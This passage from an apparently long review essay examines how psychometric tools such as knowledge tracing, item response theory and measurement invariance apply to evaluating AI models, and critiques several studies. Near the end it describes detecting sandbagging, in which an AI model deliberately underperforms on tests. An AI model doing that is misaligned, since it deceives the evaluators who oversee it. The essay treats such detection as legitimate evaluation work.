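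AI models learned the tasks in a similar order, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 and an average of 0.81. They learned copying early, followed by changes of case, word forms and translation. Their training data differed, so the order is not specific to one corpus. But some tasks are easier than others, which would produce a common order even if the models learned every task separately.

In 54 of 76 cases, AI models passed a composite task no earlier than its parts. This is weaker evidence than it seems that models build on earlier skills. If a task has two independent steps and a model is equally accurate on each, it needs about 89% accuracy on each step to reach 80% on both. Models would therefore pass composites last even if practice on the parts contributed nothing. The other 22 cases are more surprising, because a model passed the composite before at least one of its parts. It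 may have learned the composite directly, or it may have had trouble with how the simple task was presented. In the three cases where a model passed the composite before both parts, one part was always giving the first letter of a word.

The team also predicted how performance on each composite task would develop, without using that task's test results. They recorded the network's internal activity while it solved each task, then based the forecast on the learning curves of tasks with similar activity. The forecasts explained 68% to 84% of the variation over time, depending on the AI model. When the team used only simple tasks for the forecasts, the typical error grew by 13.5 percentage points, though for some AI models the explained variation hardly changed. In those cases, the team could use simple tasks to predict when a composite task would improve, but not how well the AI model would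 do on it. This fits the training experiments in which AI models had the separate skills but could not combine them.

An analyst can also look for skills in the learning curves themselves. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a network to add three-digit numbers and grouped the digits it had to predict by how their errors changed over time. Grouping by these error curves alone separated the hundreds, tens and units. They then split each change in error according to the direction in which the parameters had moved, and grouped the results again. This also revealed carrying as a separate skill. In 347 + 285, the tens digit requires both adding the tens and carrying from the units, and a single error curve mixes the two. The method resembles learning factors analysis, but it doesn't need an expert to suggest the skills.

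### What a network learns of the layer beneath

Many tasks depend on an intermediate calculation that nobody tests directly. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a game in which this calculation is known. In each round, a network receives four records that place weights in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer is to predict the category of the next board from the total in slot 1 and a switch set by earlier boards. Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 parameters on the upper layer alone, then checked what they had learned about the lower layer.

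To find out, Tsiokos trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read each slot's total from the network's internal state. For slot 1, which the predictions depended on, the probe's accuracy rose during training from 26–37% to 97–98%. For the other slots it fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still reached 38% on those slots, so some of the information remained. When he changed the game so that any slot could matter, the simple probe reached 88–95% on all five. These networks therefore mostly kept the totals that their training rewarded, rather than learning to add up the slots as a single skill.

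Even the slot that mattered caused errors. The average error was tiny, but on the worst sequences of boards the networks misplaced about 25% of the probability, as much as if they had used the rule for the wrong switch position. In a later experiment, three networks made a total of 473 gross misreadings across all 24,435 possible boards. Of these, 433 were on the 930 boards whose slot-1 total was at or next to a category boundary. An evaluator who knew about the boundaries could have predicted most of these failures, but a random sample of boards would rarely have revealed them.

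Even when a total can be read from inside a network, the network may not use it. When Tsiokos trained some networks to report the totals as well and fed those reports into the prediction, misreadings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Networks that received the exact totals as separate switches, one for each possible value, misread at most two boards, while networks that received them as ordinary numbers misread 10 to 317. In related work on arithmetic that Tsiokos cites, Darade and Thorat could read candidate intermediate results inside a network but did not find the network passing them along the routes they tested.

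Gans attributes jagged performance to gaps in what an AI model knows. Such gaps can't explain these differences, because the networks in each comparison saw the same examples. However, the networks are tiny, and Tsiokos used only three runs for each condition, so it is unclear whether large language models acquire intermediate skills in the same patchy way.

### Disabling parts of the network

A probe shows what a network contains. To find out what the network needs for a task, researchers can disable part of it and measure what it can no longer do. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, applied this method to ten abilities and ten benchmarks. They had the language model o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability, then scored every parameter by how much it seemed to affect the answers. They then set the top 1.024% of parameters for that ability to zero,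 leaving alone the attention layers, which connect different parts of a text. The impact of an ability on a benchmark is

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy from guessing).

An impact of 1 means that the AI model lost everything it had gained over guessing. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Ability suggested by its label | Impact | Ability with the highest impact | Impact |
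|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge | 0.091 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Commonsense and temporal reasoning (tied) | 0.033 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | Quantitative reasoning | 0.069 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning | 0.064 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels are poor guides to what the benchmarks measure. That would fit the jingle fallacy, but the method may also have failed to isolate the abilities. All ten sets of questions were multiple choice, so some of the chosen parameters may be used for answering multiple-choice questions in general. Disabling an ability lowered the score in 95 of the 100 combinations, which could happen because the abilities share parameters or because disabling parameters damages the model generally. The paper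 doesn't report the obvious control of disabling equally many parameters at random, or parameters that matter for ordinary text.

The sizes of the impacts are also doubtful. Disabling quantitative reasoning cut accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 17.9% to 13.6%. The formula gives an impact of 0.24, but the paper lists 0.07. The profiles of three AI models had an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues compare this with a reference line at 0.5, but unrelated profiles could often score above 0.5 too. The method could help distinguish one general ability from Thomson's overlapping elements, but it needs better controls first.

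### Shared parts and separate shortcuts

Training that improves a part of a network should help with every task that uses that part, whereas improving a shortcut for one task should help only with that task. Minniti and colleagues found signs that the training data can determine whether a network develops shared parts or separate shortcuts. They used pairs of puzzles in which the answer to the "child" combines the answer to the "parent" with a further parity calculation. When children appeared about as often as parents, the networks learned the parents first, as they would if they reused the parents' answers. When children appeared five times as often, with the right answers unchanged, the networks learned most of the children first, and their errors fitted direct shortcuts better than reuse. The evidence for shortcuts is stronger than the evidence for reuse, because the errors fitted both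 explanations equally well when the frequencies were nearly equal.

The same team also found signs of reuse in a more ordinary task. They trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to write numbers in words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They then built a simplified copy with 13 units from its checkpoints, which agreed with the original on 84.7% of the predicted words. Units in the copy passed results to one another, and the copy performed much worse when the team removed those messages. This shows reuse in the copy, but the original may have worked differently, since the team did not cut the corresponding connections there.

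An AI model can be consistent or inconsistent under either arrangement. Separate parts can cover a skill completely, as in the earlier example of a model that has stored every three-digit sum. A shared part can be inaccurate, or the model may not use it for some tasks. When Tsiokos gave every network in a group the exact totals, some still failed his tests of prediction.

Internal structure can still affect how far an ability extends. The number-naming network had trained on only 300 numbers and did worst on numbers with zeros inside, such as 3002. Minniti and colleagues wrote a short number-naming program, turned it into a network of 20 linked units, and trained a larger Transformer to match the units' intermediate results as well as give the right words. This Transformer scored 94.7% on a broad test, compared with 84.9% for an identical one trained on the words alone. On numbers with zeros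 inside, the scores were 89.0% and 61.7%. The extra guidance made accuracy far more even across different kinds of numbers, but the Transformer still got about one in nine of the numbers with zeros inside wrong.

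## Where models of human learners fail for neural networks

Researchers developed knowledge tracing, cognitive diagnosis and item response theory for people, and these methods rely on facts about people that hardly need checking. For example, a tutor can count a student's exercises, and two students in a class are separate people. Such assumptions fail for neural networks, and an evaluator can correct for only some of the failures.

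### Practice that can be counted

The additive factors model needs the number of times a student has practised each skill. Outsiders can't count, for example, the fraction problems in most AI models' pretraining text, so they can't tell a model that learns quickly from one that has had far more practice. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave two exams to six chatbots. They acknowledge that the newer chatbots may have scored very high because they had seen questions from the exams in training.

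The best remedy is to use AI models with published training data, so that an analyst can count the relevant examples. Another is to give every AI model the same extra practice before the test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) mentions this option as an advantage of studying machines. If one AI model has trained on 10,000 problems of the kind in the test and another on 100, giving each 5,000 more reduces the ratio between them from 100 to about 3. This evens out familiarity with the type of problem but does nothing about memorised items. It also changes what the score means, because users get the AI model without the extra practice.

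### Learning without loss

Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a student never forgets a rule, which is reasonable within a single lesson. But developers keep training an AI model after it has learned a skill, and later training can undo earlier learning. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B on synthetic data lowered its score on the MATH problems from 46.2% to 39.7%. About 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, which implies that about 2.6% went from wrong to right.

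Some of these changes are due to luck. An AI model that guesses at random on four-option questions will get about 19% of them right the first time and wrong the second (0.25 × 0.75), though it has forgotten nothing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore corrects for chance. It also compares results item by item and counts changes in both directions, because an average score would hide the forgetting completely if the model gained as many items as it lost. In the Qwen experiment, luck alone would have produced about as many gains as losses, so much of the loss is probably real.

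An AI model that stops using a skill may still have it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks trained on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned on text generated without some of those rules. The networks soon stopped behaving as they had learned to, but their internal representations and their ability to make predictions from them deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. A knowledge-tracing model fitted to the networks' output would have recorded the skill as lost while the networks still had it.

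Knowledge tracing can include a forgetting rate, but one fixed rate won't fit a neural network, because how much the network forgets depends on what it learns next. In the agent experiments described earlier, training on household chores lowered performance on laboratory work more than training on shopping did. It is therefore safer to retest every new version of an AI model than to rely on results from an earlier one.

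### A learner who stays the same during the test

Examiners assume that a student's ability hardly changes during a test. An AI model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, but the text it is given changes and can affect its answers. Sühr and colleagues kept GPT-4's earlier questionnaire answers in the prompt, while Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, asked each question separately. Zeinfeld and colleagues attached a whole exam as one file. When questions share a conversation, an early answer can influence later ones, which violates local independence even if a single ability explains everything else.

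Tools have a larger effect. An AI model that can run a short program may pass arithmetic items it would otherwise fail, as phi-2 did on the altered school problems. The solution is to treat the whole set-up as the test-taker, including the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting, and to start a new conversation for each item. The results then describe only that set-up, so a company that gives the same AI model different tools has to test it again.

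### Constant guess and slip rates

Cognitive diagnosis models such as DINA give each item one guess rate and one slip rate. For an AI model, both can change with the wording, the order of the answer options and random sampling. Jung and colleagues tested 17 AI models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Answers were acceptably stable across rephrased questions but much less stable when the order of the answer options was reversed, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Reversing the options has little effect on people. The effect on AI models may be smaller on ability tests because, unlike attitude questions, they have right answers that help keep responses consistent.

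Suppose an AI model has a 50% chance of having a skill and a guess rate of 0.2. Under one prompt its slip rate is 0.05, and under another it is 0.4. After one wrong answer, the chance that it has the skill is

- 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.4) ≈ 6% under the first prompt;
- 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 33% under the second.

Pooling the two prompts gives an average slip rate of 22%, which is wrong for both. An analyst can avoid this by asking each item several times under each prompt and estimating the two rates separately.

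Sampling also affects the skill labels when a language model writes them. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) cites a study in which the same AI model, at the same settings, produced a different Q-matrix when asked again. The new labels changed the skill diagnoses of many test-takers, and a majority vote over several runs did not remove the problem.

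### Independent test-takers

Most of the statistical models in this field treat each test-taker as a separate case. But many of the roughly 4,500 AI models that Sühr and colleagues count on the Open LLM Leaderboard are close relatives, as noted earlier. If n AI models come in families of m, and the results of two family members on an item correlate at r, the sample is about as informative for estimating that item's pass rate as

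n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent cases. With 4,500 AI models in families of 100 and r = 0.5, this gives 4,500 / 50.5 ≈ 89. The number 4,500 is therefore no defence against the estimation problems that Jiang and colleagues found in small samples.

Repeated runs of one AI model are even less independent. Zeinfeld and colleagues created 120 "artificial students" by running six chatbots 20 times each. If two runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.9, the 120 runs provide less information than seven independent test-takers would.

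An analyst can keep one AI model from each family, or add a term to the statistical model for what members of a family share. When testing predictions, the analyst should hold out whole families, because otherwise the data used for fitting may include a near copy of the AI model being predicted. Even with these steps, the families are not fully independent, since different developers train on much of the same text.

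### Measurement invariance

Suppose a student and an AI model both score 70% on a chemistry exam. An examiner who concludes that they are equally good at chemistry is assuming *measurement invariance*, meaning that the exam measures the same thing in the same way in both populations. Sühr and colleagues use a formal definition by the psychometrician William Meredith. Let X be the results, ξ the trait that the test should measure, g the group, and F the probability distribution of the results. Then, for every level of the trait,

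F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

The condition is that once the analyst knows a test-taker's level of the trait, knowing their group doesn't help her predict their results. If a human and an AI model are equally good at chemistry, but the human has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and the model has a 40% chance, the exam fails this condition.

Analysts usually test weaker conditions with a one-factor version of the factor model described earlier:

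Xⱼ = αⱼ + λⱼξ + εⱼ.

The added term αⱼ is the expected result on item j when the trait is zero. *Metric invariance* requires only that the loadings λⱼ be the same in both groups. Comparing the groups' averages also requires each αⱼ to be the same in both groups.

For example, suppose a chemistry exam has five text questions and five diagram questions, each worth one mark. A student and an AI model know the same amount of chemistry, and each has an 80% chance of answering any text question correctly. On the diagram questions, the student's chance is still 80%, but the model's is 40%. The student's expected score is 8 and the model's is 6, and this gap comes from the model's weaker ability to read diagrams rather than from a difference in chemistry knowledge.

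Sühr and colleagues argue that it is a basic error to treat an AI model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait without first checking invariance. Test publishers choose and calibrate questions using a defined group of people, which doesn't include AI models. The trait itself may also be different in AI models, or may not exist. They want researchers to build new tests for AI models, starting with the ways in which the models actually differ. Their worry is partly practical. GPT-4's result on the American bar exam encouraged people to trust AI models with legal work, yet a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI had invented. A weaker AI model may have invented those cases, so the example illustrates the risk but doesn't show whether GPT-4's exam result was misleading.

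### Evidence from personality and attitude questionnaires

Most of the direct evidence on invariance comes from questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality test 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to it and about 6% in GPT-4's.

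This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 470 people differed from one another, while the 100 runs came from one AI model and differed only through random sampling. If open-mindedness barely varied across the runs, it could hardly explain much. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that invariance also failed when researchers created variation in other ways, such as assigning the model different personas.

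Their warning about average scores is more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 5, an AI model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for "is talkative" but 2 for "tends to be quiet", because the test reverses the second score. The average is 3, close to a typical person's, so a human-like average is almost no evidence about personality.

Comparisons across many AI models avoid the problem of repeated runs. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 AI models. One component explained 47.1% of the variance in scores, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, values and thinking style. AI models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other gave more socially desirable answers. These two tendencies only partly explain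 the component, since six ratings of the statements' content together explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the statements were tied to it. But a large general factor can evidently come from a style of answering, without reflecting any human trait. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, had found that the structure of personality answers in three AI models differed from the human one.

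Questionnaire scores can also be a misleading guide to behaviour. Jung and colleagues compared AI models' sexism scores with the reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and their racism scores with the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and Black users. The correlations were negative, from weak to strong, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended, if anything, to behave with more bias.

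These results do not directly apply to ability tests. An AI model's description of itself on a questionnaire may be false, but a model that solves an equation has succeeded on that item, regardless of what trait the equation was meant to measure. Invariance matters for ability tests only when the evaluator draws conclusions beyond the test items.

### Evidence from ability tests

Zeinfeld and colleagues looked for differential item functioning between people and chatbots. The six chatbots were an older and a newer version of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. For each question, they used logistic regression to compare students and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the exam. They flagged 10 of 22 questions on a school chemistry test and 10 of 40 on the quantitative part of a university entrance exam. The table shows four of the flagged chemistry questions.

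| What the question requires | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Applying conservation of mass to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| Interpreting a partial picture of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Inferring from the wording that gas volumes are proportional to amounts | 78% | 37% |

The overall averages were similar, so they would not have shown these differences. A student who struggles with the picture probably has trouble with the chemistry too, but a chatbot may know the chemistry and still misread the picture.

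To check for false alarms, the team replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. The method never flagged a question on the entrance exam, but it repeatedly flagged a few on the chemistry test that had little relation to the rest of the test, including one of the original ten.

However, this check doesn't reproduce the structure of the chatbot data. Each random group contained 60 different students, while the chatbot group contained many runs of only six chatbots. A fairer check would be to choose six students, make 20 slightly varied copies of each one's answers, and count the questions the method flags. Any six people have their own strengths and weaknesses, so the method might flag many. The results are therefore good evidence that these six chatbots differed from students on particular questions, but weaker evidence about chatbots in general.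 The explanations are also tentative, because the two chemistry experts knew which group each question favoured before looking for reasons and did not examine the unflagged questions.

An evaluator who compares AI models only with each other still needs some invariance among them. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training that raises a model's law accuracy by ten points adds about 1.3 points to its MMLU score, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 0.2. This difference would not mean that the model trained in law had gained six times as much general ability as the one trained in chemistry. Paquin and Jain found differences between model families on many MMLU items, which suggests that this is a real problem.

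Analysts usually correct for this by giving each flagged item a separate difficulty in each group and using the unflagged items as a common scale. This works when a few items function differently between the groups. When nearly half do, as on the chemistry test, the analyst can't be sure which half is fair.

### Language models as simulated students

Testing new exam questions on students is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. These trials compare people and language models on the same questions, using the same statistical models.

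Simulated students preserve some of the order of question difficulty, but not its overall level or spread. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite an algebra study in which GPT-3.5's difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human ones. But the typical error was 1.90, when the real difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. AI models usually find the questions easier than students do, and their answers vary less. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) finds that AI models are also poor at identifying which reading questions separate strong students from weak ones. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 AI models in three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace students in a pilot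 test.

More capable AI models can be worse at imitating students of different levels. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Benedetto and colleagues, who asked AI models to answer science questions as students of different levels. A monotonicity score measured whether accuracy rose with the level requested. GPT-3.5 scored 0.86, while the stronger GPT-4 scored only 0.74. An AI model told to act like a weak student still has all its knowledge, and a stronger model has more to suppress.

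The lack of weak students is especially clear in a study of self-reported computer and phone skills. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 personas of matching age, sex, region and education, all played by one AI model. People chose the lowest answer for 21.5% of the computer questions, and the personas for 0.2%. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary schooling, 86.3% chose the lowest answer to every computer question, but none of the matching personas did. The spread of the personas' scores was 0.62 times the human spread for computer skills and 0.73 times for phone skills. Changing the instructions, reversing the answer options and adding details about each person's access to technology did not restore the missing low scores.

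The personas' answers were still highly consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient of about 0.94. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports similarly excessive coherence on four questionnaires, where the general factor's share of the common variance was 0.08 to 0.12 higher in AI models than in people. An analyst who took coherent answers as a sign of a good simulation would have been wrong in both studies.

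Zhou and colleagues partly fixed this problem by telling the AI model which skills each simulated student had. They used a fractions test with 15 items and five skills, taken by 536 school students. Without these skill profiles, the difficulty estimates from Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real difficulties and a typical error of 6.31. With random profiles, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 1.30. With profiles in the same proportions as in the real class, both were 0.90. This was the best result among eight AI model settings, and it used information from the same students the model was simulating.

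The improvement suggests that an AI model can work out which fraction problems a student without a given skill would fail. It is not evidence that the model's own failures follow those skills, because the researchers wrote the skills into the prompt.

### When prediction is enough

A statistical model can predict well without describing how the test-taker works. The Rasch model, which assumes a single ability, predicted students' state test scores about as well as a model with 78 separate skills, but few teachers would conclude that mathematics is a single ability. For some uses, an evaluator of AI models needs only good predictions.

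A shortened benchmark can predict the full benchmark's total score even when the items share no skill. The prediction needs a new check when developers change their training methods, because the old pattern may not continue. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can also rank AI models reliably without measuring a trait, but they cite evidence that rankings stay stable across tests only when the models learned from the same data.

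Item response theory is also useful for monitoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use it to detect sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately does worse than it can, and changes that a developer has not announced. An honest but weak model should fail mostly hard items. If a model fails easy items while passing hard ones, or departs from its own earlier pattern, the evaluator has a reason to investigate, even without a theory of how the model answers.

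Even a human scale can be useful in this way. Song and Hong fixed each question's difficulty at its human value and then placed the AI model's answers on that scale, which is how they found that the low end was missing. This method does not assume that people and AI models share a trait, but it also does not justify saying that an AI model is as skilled as the people who get the same score.

Even when performance on one ability predicts performance on another across AI models, training a model on the first may not improve the second. To decide what to train, a developer therefore needs to run a training experiment on the model she intends to improve.

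Predicting an AI model's performance on familiar kinds of questions is not enough for a safety case about untested situations. A formula fitted to the model's results on chat questions may predict its results on other chat questions very well, but it contains no information about what happens when the model gets a new tool or a longer task.
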